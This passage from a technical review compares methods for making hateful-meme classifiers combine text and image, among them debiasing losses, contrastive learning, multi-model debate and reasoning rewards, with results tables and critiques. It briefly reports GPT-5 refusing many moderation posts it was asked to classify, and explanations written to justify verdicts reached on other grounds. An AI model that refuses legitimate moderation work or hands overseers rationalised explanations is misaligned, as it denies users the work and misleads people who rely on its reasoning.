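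Product-of-experts training, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, applied to this problem, starts with a model that can learn only the shortcut. The researchers freeze that model and train a new one alongside it, multiplying the probabilities b and p that the two models give each class:

p̂ ∝ p × b

The loss uses the combined probability p̂, but only the new model learns, and only the new model makes predictions after training.

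The toy set of 100 memes illustrates the effect. A text rule is right on 80 of them, and a joint rule is right on all 100. Suppose the frozen model gives the text rule's answer a probability of 80%, and the new model starts at 50% for every meme.

| At the start of training | Ordinary training | With the frozen text model |
|---|---|---|
| Error on each of the 80 memes the text rule gets right | 0.5 | 0.2 |
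| Error on each of the 20 exceptions | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Push towards the text rule | 30 | 0 |
| Push towards the joint rule | 50 | 32 |

Training does not push the new model towards the text rule, because the 80 small errors and the 20 large ones cancel out. But the push towards the joint rule is 32, the same as in ordinary training once the model has learned the text rule. The method therefore removes the shortcut without making the joint rule easier to find, and the new model can still memorise the 20 exceptions.

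Multiplying the probabilities is justified if the shortcut and the remaining evidence are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues broke this condition in a synthetic three-class test by adding a signal that showed when the shortcut was unreliable. The new model then learned to work against the shortcut, giving an average probability of 22.5% to the class the shortcut favored, compared with an unbiased figure of 33%. Memes probably break the condition too, since a picture can change which label a sentence supports.

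Clark and colleagues therefore let the new model decide how much to rely on the frozen one for each item x:

log p̂ = log p + g(x) log b + constant

The model learns g(x), a non-negative weight on the frozen model's contribution. It can set g(x) close to zero and learn the shortcut itself, so an added penalty keeps the frozen model's contribution from becoming too weak.

The table shows results on VQA-CP v2, the visual question answering dataset that Agrawal and colleagues re-split so that common answers differ between training and test. The last row gives results for functional-entropy regularisation, explained below.

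| Method | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|
| RUBi | 38.5 → 47.1 |
| Product of experts | 39.2 → 39.9 |
| Product with learned g(x) | 39.2 → 48.7 |
| Product with learned g(x) and penalty | 39.2 → 52.1 |
| The same, plus functional-entropy regularisation | 52.1 → 54.6 |

The simple product barely helped. Clark and colleagues had no suitable validation set, so they chose the strength of the penalty on the test set. With RUBi, accuracy rose from 43% to 69% on yes-or-no questions but stayed at 43% on questions that called for neither a yes-or-no answer nor a number. A model can gain on yes-or-no questions simply by choosing the common training answer less often. Cadene and colleagues also balanced the answers to each type of question during training, which gave 42.1% accuracy without a new loss.

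These methods can reduce accuracy when the shortcut still works. RUBi lowered accuracy on the ordinary VQA v2 dataset from 63.1% to 61.2%. In meme classifiers, accuracy could drop on memes with openly hateful text. A frozen text model would already classify these correctly, so the new model would learn less from them and might miss them when used alone. A text filter added afterwards would catch them but would also flag memes whose picture makes the text harmless.

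*Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) adapts the idea to large vision-language models. It trains separate parts of the model on altered pictures and altered texts. A learned router then chooses which parts to use for each item because, according to the paper, items differ in the kind and strength of their bias.

### Keeping both inputs active

Gat, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Bias in Multi-modal Classifiers*, penalise a model whose predictions hardly respond to one of its inputs. They consider small random changes to one modality and let f be the cross-entropy between the predictions for the changed and original inputs. The functional entropy of f is

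Ent(f) = E[f log f] − E[f] log E[f]

where E is the average over the random changes. It is zero if f never varies, as happens when the model ignores that modality. Because this quantity is hard to estimate, Gat and colleagues use a related one, the functional Fisher information, which sets an upper limit on it:

I = E[‖∇f‖² / f]

Here ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to the changed input. For a meme classifier, the training objective would be

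L = cross-entropy loss + λ (1/I_text + 1/I_image)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the classifier ignores the picture, I_image is close to zero and the penalty is very large. However, raising an upper limit on functional entropy doesn't guarantee that the entropy itself rises.

Gat and colleagues tested their penalty on digits whose colour predicted the label in training but was missing in the test. The penalty raised accuracy at the end of training from 41.1% to 96.2%. The ordinary network had peaked at 98.3% earlier in training, so the penalty mainly stopped it from coming to rely on colour later.

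The gains on less artificial tasks are smaller. On SocialIQ, the set of questions about videos, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 67.9%, but Gat, Schwartz and Schwing later reached 68.7% with a classifier that was given only the proposed answer. On VQA-CP v2, accuracy rose by 18 points on number questions and fell by about one point on questions outside the yes-or-no and number categories.

A classifier can respond to an input without using it correctly. It could avoid the penalty by reacting to a picture's brightness, or by adding separate scores for text and image.

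*UniSafe* (Antar, Ador and colleagues, 2026) directly tests modality dropout on memes, randomly hiding the text or the image during training. The aim was a classifier that would still work if a meme's picture failed to load or its text was missing. The model uses frozen CLIP encoders with small trainable layers on top, and averages the text and image features before classification. The table gives AUROC in percent on the 500 validation memes of the Hateful Memes dataset, averaged over three training runs.

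| UniSafe version | Text and image | Image only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| With modality dropout | 68.7 | 65.1 | 64.9 |
| Without modality dropout | 68.9 | 64.2 | 64.8 |
| With dropout, without the alignment term | 68.7 | 65.1 | 64.9 |

The alignment term, which encourages similar features for a meme's text and image, made almost no difference. Dropout raised the image-only score by 0.9 points, which is more than the standard deviation between runs (up to 0.6 points). It slightly lowered the score with both inputs, but only by about as much as that score varies between runs, so the drop could be due to chance.

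Dropout can also teach a classifier to decide from one modality. UniSafe hides each input with a probability of 30% and draws again if both would be missing, so 46% of training examples have only one input. If the hateful equivalent of the skunk meme appears without its picture, the classifier learns to flag a friendly sentence. When the same sentence also appears in a harmless meme, the two labels counteract each other, but many memes have no such counterpart. Developers could avoid the problem by hiding the picture only when the text has the same label as the whole meme, but they would need separate labels for each part.

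UniSafe averages the text and image features and passes them to a linear classifier, so its score is the sum of a text score and an image score. Neither dropout nor any training objective would let it classify the crossed set of tumbleweed and crowd memes correctly.

### Separating similar memes with opposite labels

Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, introduced RGCL specifically for hateful memes. They noticed that a classifier often gives a hateful meme and its benign confounder very similar features, because the two share a text or a picture. RGCL trains the classifier to separate them, in four steps:

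1. Encode all the training memes with a frozen CLIP-based model and a small trainable network.
2. For each meme, find the most similar meme with the same label and the most similar meme with the opposite label, which is often a confounder.
3. Update the trainable network to bring the same-label memes together and push the opposite-label memes apart, including others in the same batch.
4. Encode the training memes again after each epoch, so that the next search uses the new features.

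With only one opposite-label meme, the contrastive part of the loss is

L = −log [e^(s₊) / (e^(s₊) + e^(s₋))]

where s₊ is the cosine similarity to the same-label meme and s₋ the similarity to the opposite-label one. Both lie between −1 and 1. If s₊ is 0.8 and s₋ is 0.7, the loss is 0.64, and it falls to 0.19 if training moves s₋ to −0.75. The full objective adds the ordinary classification loss.

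This loss discourages a text shortcut when the training set contains image confounders. If the features depended only on the text, a hateful meme and its image confounder would have identical features, so s₋ would be 1 and the loss could never fall below 0.69. Text confounders discourage features that depend only on the picture in the same way. In a dataset without confounders, the nearest meme with the opposite label may differ in both text and picture, so the loss discourages both shortcuts less.

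Mei and colleagues built RGCL on HateCLIPper, an earlier CLIP-based classifier, and tested which parts of the method mattered on Hateful Memes.

| Training method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HateCLIPper, ordinary training | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| RGCL | 78.8 | 87.0 |
| RGCL without the search for opposite-label memes | 77.1 | 86.1 |
| RGCL without the search for same-label memes | 77.3 | 86.0 |
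| RGCL without either search | 76.8 | 85.5 |

Searching for similar memes with opposite labels added 1.7 points of accuracy. Mei and colleagues report that performance fell when Lippe and colleagues earlier tried contrastive training with random opposite-label memes. Random memes usually differ in many ways, so a model can separate them without learning what makes one of two similar memes hateful and the other not.

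Mei and colleagues also selected 24 confounder memes from the validation set. Accuracy on them rose from 66.7% (16 correct) to 83.3% (20 correct). This result is more direct evidence about unimodal shortcuts than overall accuracy is, but the improvement amounts to four memes. Accuracy also counts each meme separately, so it doesn't show how often the classifier got both memes in a pair right.

LMM-RGCL, the 2025 extension by Mei and colleagues, applies the method to large vision-language models in two stages. The first stage fine-tunes the model to write "benign" or "hateful" while training a separate classifier on its internal features. The second freezes the model and trains only the classifier and a small network that feeds into it, using the contrastive and classification losses. The table gives accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and after LMM-RGCL.

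| Model | Hateful Memes | HarMeme | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.7 → 80.9 | 79.1 → 88.2 | 73.9 → 79.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 76.2 → 79.1 | 82.5 → 87.7 | 68.6 → 79.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 78.6 → 82.1 | 85.9 → 88.1 | 72.4 → 79.9 |

All these gains are statistically significant, but the comparison combines the effects of the contrastive loss, the second stage and the separate classifier. The gains on MAMI are more than twice those on Hateful Memes, although only Hateful Memes was designed around benign confounders. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better classification in general. The original RGCL also transferred poorly to other datasets, which suggests that training a model to separate memes in one collection does not produce a rule that works everywhere.

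### Is equal use of text and image the right goal?

The main objection to balancing is that one modality may carry more information than the other. Kiela and colleagues found that when only one modality of a meme was hateful, it was almost always the text, so a good classifier should often rely more on text. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that sound and video usually contribute unequally. A classifier forced to use text and image equally could miss an insult written over a sunset, because the sunset gives no evidence of hate.

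The objection applies less to a method judged on memes whose label depends on both inputs. Suppose one method raises the picture's share of a classifier's Shapley values from 20% to 50% but leaves the correct flip rate at 16%. Another leaves the share at 20% but raises the correct flip rate to 40%. The second method produces a classifier that is better at using text and image together, even though the first produces more balanced Shapley values.

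Saha and colleagues' correct flip rate can measure this if the test includes both pairs of memes with the same text and pairs with the same picture. A separate score on openly hateful text would show whether a method has made the classifier worse at these easier cases. Sets of four memes that combine two texts with two pictures would also detect classifiers that simply add a text score to an image score, however well they balance the two.

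Balancing may also leave part of the problem unsolved, because slowing the text encoder would not prevent the memorisation that Kontras and colleagues found in their synthetic experiment. A greater variety of examples whose meaning depends on text and image together might prevent it, since a network can memorise a few exceptions more easily than thousands.

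## Do prompting, debate and rewards for reasoning help?

Vision-language models can write out their reasoning before judging a meme, so developers can also try to improve that reasoning. They can ask a model to describe the picture and the text before judging the two together, have models debate whether the meme is hateful, or train a model with rewards for good explanations. The first two methods need no training, so developers can also use them with commercial models.

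### Describing each part first

Saha and colleagues compared three prompts. The plain prompt asks for a verdict and an explanation. The step-by-step prompt asks the model to describe the meme, explain what the text means in that visual context, and then judge. The decomposed prompt asks it to describe the picture without the text, explain the text without the picture, and then judge the combination. Each cell below gives macro-F1 for the three prompts in that order. The average includes a sixth open model.

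| Model | MuPHI | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.6 / 53.9 / 75.6 | 53.0 / 43.3 / 49.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 57.0 / 62.2 / 63.2 | 45.8 / 51.6 / 56.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 67.3 / 55.9 / 71.1 | 55.2 / 46.1 / 64.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 48.8 / 48.3 / 75.5 | 52.9 / 42.0 / 60.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.9 / 52.6 / 67.0 | 63.1 / 40.6 / 52.4 |
| Average of six open models | 53.4 / 54.9 / 70.9 | 54.5 / 45.4 / 56.7 |
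| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 / 81.2 / 77.7 | 71.7 / 67.1 / 68.3 |

On MuPHI, the decomposed prompt raised the open models' scores by 17.5 points on average but lowered GPT-5.5's by 3.4. On Hateful Memes, it raised the scores of three open models and lowered those of the other three. The step-by-step prompt lowered six of the seven models' scores on Hateful Memes.

Saha and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's loss to the fact that, unlike the open models, it was not flagging too many memes to begin with. This suggests that the decomposed prompt helps partly by making models flag less. But the prompts also differ in other ways. The plain and step-by-step prompts include the phrase "cross-modal harm mechanism", which presupposes harm. The decomposed prompt omits "harm" from this phrase and requires a final line with a 1 or a 0. Either change could reduce false alarms without improving the model's ability to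 combine text and image.

Their results also show that a model can score higher on MuPHI without combining image and text. LLaVA-1.5 had a macro-F1 of 49.1 when it saw the whole meme and 67.7 when it saw only the text. Hiding the picture helped this model about as much as the decomposed prompt helped the average open model.

### A courtroom debate

ARCADE, a method that Sun and colleagues introduced with the H-VLI benchmark, puts each post on trial:

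1. A prosecutor looks for openly hateful words or symbols. This step is the gate.
2. If it finds any, the trial is short. The prosecutor lists up to three pieces of evidence, and a defender answers once.
3. If it finds none, the prosecutor searches again for stereotypes, metaphors and coded language. If it still finds nothing, ARCADE labels the post not hateful without consulting a judge. Otherwise the two sides argue for three rounds, or two on Hateful Memes.
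4. The judge reads the post and the arguments and gives a verdict.

In the main tests, Qwen3-VL-Plus played both the prosecutor and the defender, and the model under test served only as the judge. The table shows accuracy on the yes-or-no version of H-VLI with a single prompt and with ARCADE. In the Normal group, one part is hateful but the whole is not, while in the Hard group both parts are misleading.

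| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.6 → 92.6 | 50.7 → 87.2 | 24.8 → 69.1 | 74.3 → 88.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.9 → 94.4 | 31.8 → 72.6 | 12.4 → 61.8 | 67.6 → 84.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7 → 89.6 | 39.5 → 77.1 | 61.5 → 78.8 | 76.4 → 85.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 94.3 → 92.8 | 47.0 → 67.8 | 31.5 → 51.5 | 73.9 → 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1 → 87.5 | 61.3 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.4 | 81.9 → 83.0 |

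All nine models that Sun and colleagues tested improved overall but got worse on Easy, by 0.2 to 13.3 points. GPT-5's gain is larger if refusals count as errors. It refused 259 of the 1,178 posts with the single prompt and 81 with ARCADE, so its share of correct answers rose from 58% to 82%. Sun and colleagues suggest that assessing other models' arguments triggers fewer refusals than analysing hateful material directly.

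GPT-5 did better on Hard even without a debate. It scored 69.2% there with a single prompt that asked it to choose among six classes, although it refused many of those posts. On Normal, the same prompt reached only 55.6%, compared with 87.2% for ARCADE. The debate therefore helps GPT-5 most clearly by reducing how often it wrongly flags posts whose overall meaning is harmless. GPT-4o also stopped flagging the post condemning a transphobic meme after the defender pointed out that the post's text called the meme hate speech.

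The debate raised accuracy on Hateful Memes by only 1.3 to 4.4 points, and it increased false alarms for some models. On 1,000 test memes, GPT-5-mini's recall rose from 66.3% to 82.3% and its accuracy from 75.8% to 77.1%. These figures imply it caught about 78 more hateful memes and wrongly flagged about 65 more harmless ones.

Sun and colleagues also tested parts of the method with Qwen3-VL-Plus in every role.

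| Version | H-VLI accuracy, six classes | Hateful Memes accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 70.6 | 69.8 |
| Long debate on every post, no gate | 74.5 | 72.2 |
| Gate, one round of debate | 78.0 | 73.3 |
| Gate, two rounds | 77.7 | 73.5 |
| Gate, three rounds | 80.0 | 71.9 |
| Gate, four rounds | 77.8 | – |

One round with the gate gives most of the benefit. The differences between one and four rounds are small and come from single runs in which the debaters' answers were partly random, so they may be due to chance. The main results use the number of rounds that scored best on the same test items.

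The judge's strength affects accuracy more than the debaters' strength. When the weaker Qwen-VL-Plus argued and Qwen3-VL-Plus judged, accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 70.3% when they swapped roles. With the weaker model in every role, accuracy was 62.0%.

These tests don't separate the effect of the debate from the effect of the hints in its prompts. The single prompt defines hate speech and lists its categories, while the prosecutor's prompt also mentions stereotypes, dog whistles and dehumanising metaphors. Adding the same hints to the single prompt, or asking one model several times and taking a majority vote, might recover part of the gain.

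The paper acknowledges the extra computation but gives no figures. Based on its description of the method, a short trial takes about four model calls, a dismissal two and a three-round debate eight. On H-VLI, the gate sent 748 posts to short trials and 250 to long debates, and ARCADE dismissed 174, for an average of about 4.6 calls per post. Harmless posts did not take fewer calls, because 156 of the 361 pairs with nothing hateful in the text, the image or their combination still went to a long debate.

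All 174 dismissals on H-VLI were correct. On Hateful Memes, however, ARCADE dismissed a sexist joke about putting too much soap in the dishwasher because the prosecutor didn't recognise "dishwasher" as slang for a woman. Dismissed posts never reach the judge, so the judge could not correct the mistake.

### Rewarding the reasoning

Saha and colleagues' training method, CHIL (Compositional Harm Interpretation Learning), starts with ordinary fine-tuning on the labels. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers for each meme and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each answer must describe the picture and text, explain what they mean together, and give a verdict. Its reward is

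R = R_label + λ c R_reasoning

R_label is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. A separate language model, the verifier, grades the reasoning on whether it identifies the evidence, links the text and image, and supports the verdict. λ sets the weight of this grade. The gate c is 1 if the verdict is correct and a smaller number, γ, if it is wrong, so a fluent argument for the wrong verdict gets little credit.

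Suppose λ is 0.5, γ is 0.2, reasoning grades run from 0 to 1 and, for simplicity, the group has four answers. The last column shows each reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This value determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer.

| Answer | Reasoning grade | Reward | Standardised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, links text and picture | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
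| Correct, hardly links them | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| Wrong, links them fluently | 1.0 | −0.90 | −0.96 |
| Wrong, hardly links them | 0.2 | −0.98 | −1.03 |

The reasoning grade matters most for memes that the model always classifies correctly. If only the label is rewarded, all its answers get the same score, so training can't favor one over another. However, the verifier receives the meme's text and the model's description but not the picture, so it can't check whether the description is accurate.

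The next table gives macro-F1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Training | MuPHI | Hateful Memes | Harm-C | Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on labels | 90.0 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 |
| Fine-tuning on labels and explanations | 78.4 | 61.9 | 38.3 | 54.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, label reward only | 95.8 | 77.9 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
| CHIL | 96.9 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 67.7 |

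Teaching the model to imitate written explanations lowered its score on three of the four datasets. After this training, it misread the "million bucks" meme about counterfeiting as a message of financial empowerment. One possible reason for the lower scores is that the explanations average 115 words, so the verdict is only a small part of what the model learns to reproduce.

Saha and colleagues also tested CHIL on datasets the models hadn't trained on, using three models and four training sets for a total of 36 transfer tests. They report that CHIL beat label fine-tuning in all 27 tests of models trained on MuPHI, Harm-C or Harm-P, by 2.5 points on average. For models trained on Hateful Memes, CHIL raised scores on that dataset by 8.9 points on average but lowered scores in 7 of the 9 transfer tests. In one of these, Qwen2.5-VL's score on MuPHI fell from 66.5 to 49.6.

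They suspect that inconsistent labels in Hateful Memes caused these losses. A difference in definitions could also explain them, since MuPHI's definition of harmful content includes fraud and physical harm and Hateful Memes' definition doesn't. A model that learned Hateful Memes' narrower definition better would miss more of MuPHI's harmful memes.

The improvement in transfer doesn't seem to come from the reward for reasoning. The table shows average macro-F1 on the other three datasets after training on MuPHI.

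| Model | Label fine-tuning | Label reward only | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.2 | 54.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.0 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 57.7 | 55.5 | 53.9 |

Adding the reasoning reward changed transfer scores by −1.5 to +0.1 points, which is within the variation between training runs. InternVL3 did worse with CHIL than with fine-tuning, which conflicts with the report that all 27 transfer tests improved.

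The reasoning reward did improve the explanations. GPT-5.4-mini, which was not the verifier used in training, graded how well they identified why a meme was harmful or harmless. The grades rose by 0.10 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 3. The paper reports the largest increase as 18.7 points, but it is about 6% of the scale.

*ExPO-HM* (2025) also trains models to explain a hateful meme before classifying it. It reports that earlier systems of this kind did worse than simple fine-tuning, and that a yes-or-no reward gives too little guidance for reasoning. Its method combines fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on a staged sequence of tasks, and a measure called conditional decision entropy, which is how uncertain the verdict remains after the explanation. If the model then gives "hateful" a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69, and at 95% it is 0.20. *ExPO-HM* reports F1 scores up to 15% higher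 than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Low entropy means the verdict is confident, but that can happen even when the explanation is poor, so this measure doesn't replace checking the explanation's content as CHIL's verifier does.

### High scores beside low flip rates

CHIL raised the correct flip rate on counterfactual pairs by 0.4 to 3.8 points on MuPHI and 0.5 to 5.4 points on Hateful Memes, but the rates are still low. Qwen2.5-VL got both memes right in only 25.1% of MuPHI pairs, although the version trained on MuPHI had a macro-F1 of 96.9 on that benchmark.

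These two figures can't describe the same model on the same memes. An accuracy of 96.9% on a set of pairs would require a correct flip rate of at least 93.8%. The reported flip rate of 25.4% and correct flip rate of 25.1% imply an accuracy of about 62%. The table of flip rates doesn't show which dataset each model was trained on, so it may cover models trained on data other than MuPHI. The memes probably differ too, because the macro-F1 comes from 96 test memes, and an appendix lists only four complete pairs among MuPHI's test memes, too few to produce a rate of 25.1%.

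The prompting results, which involved no training, show a smaller mismatch. Qwen2.5-VL reached a macro-F1 of 75.6 with the decomposed prompt, which would imply a correct flip rate of at least 51% on equally difficult pairs. But no model exceeded about 35% on MuPHI with any prompt. Some of this gap could be chance, because the test set is small.

A high overall score and a low correct flip rate are easier to reconcile on Hateful Memes. Qwen2.5-VL's rates after CHIL imply an accuracy of about 55% on same-text pairs. If these pairs make up 40% of the test set, the model could still reach 78.5% overall by classifying 94% of the other memes correctly. To settle the question, Saha and colleagues would need to report both measures for the same trained model on the same memes.

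### Contrasting the picture with noise

Contrastive decoding changes how a model chooses each word, without retraining it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used it to help models refuse requests that are dangerous in the pictured situation. The model scores every possible next token twice, once with the real picture and once with a copy covered in random noise. The method then combines the scores:

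new score = score with real picture − α × score with noisy picture

Suppose "Sorry" scores 2 with the real picture and 1 with the noisy one, while "Sure" scores 3 with both. If these are the only two options, the model starts its answer with "Sorry" 27% of the time. With α = 0.5, both words score 1.5 and the probability rises to 50%. The method favours words that the picture supports, whether or not the model has interpreted the picture correctly.

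Liu and colleagues first tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B used pictures in these decisions. On MSSBench, which pairs the same request with a safe and an unsafe scene, its accuracy was 52.29% with the real pictures and 52.27% with blank ones. They conclude that the model relies mainly on text. But the model answered nearly every request in both conditions. With the real pictures, it was right on 94% of the safe chat cases and 7% of the unsafe ones. A model that never refuses scores 50% whatever the picture, so the test shows that pictures hardly affected refusals, but it doesn't show whether the model understood them.

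Contrastive decoding raised accuracy to 57.5%. Most of the improvement came from household-assistant tasks, where accuracy on unsafe cases rose from 14.5% to 29.1%, compared with a rise from 7.3% to 9.5% in chat.

The full method also uses a second model to judge whether the request is safe in the pictured situation, then makes refusal words more or less likely at the start of the answer. It raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 53.4% to 65.0%, compared with 56.9% for contrastive decoding alone and 57.6% for the second model's verdict alone. It took 15% to 24% more time and needs the model's score for every possible next token, which many commercial services don't provide.

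These experiments concern requests, not hateful memes. In a meme, noise would also obscure the words printed on the picture, so the subtraction could strengthen the text's influence too. Developers could avoid this by adding the noise before printing the text on the picture.

### Does the explanation show what drove the verdict?

A model's explanation can be convincing without having influenced its verdict. If the model gives the verdict first, as the plain prompt allows, the explanation can't have affected it. If the explanation comes first, it may have affected the verdict, but the model might have reached the same verdict without it.

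Saha and colleagues checked whether each explanation supported the model's own verdict, and between 70.8% and 95.8% did, depending on the model and prompt. Explanations that contradict the verdict clearly didn't determine it, but even those that support it may have been added to justify a decision made for other reasons.

Models can write such justifications for whatever label they are given. To produce MuPHI's reference explanations, Saha and colleagues gave three models the correct label and told them to argue for it, then had another model merge the results. GPT-5.4-mini compared the merged explanations with ones that people had corrected, and gave the merged ones more than 9 out of 10 for both visual content and coherence.

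The judge can also give the wrong reason for a correct verdict. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, it correctly flagged a post about Muslims but said the post stereotyped them as backward, when the post made a cruder sexual insinuation. The verdict still counts as correct when accuracy is scored, but a moderator who relied on the explanation would misunderstand the post.

Changing a model's explanation gives stronger evidence of whether it affects the verdict than reading it does. A tester could stop the model after it has described the skunk in a meme, replace "skunk" with "roses" in the description, and let it continue. If it still calls the meme an insult, the description probably didn't determine the verdict. ARCADE includes a similar test, which kept Qwen3-VL-Plus as the judge but replaced its arguments with those of a weaker model. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 73.8%, so the arguments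 affected some verdicts, though the test doesn't show which arguments mattered for any particular post.
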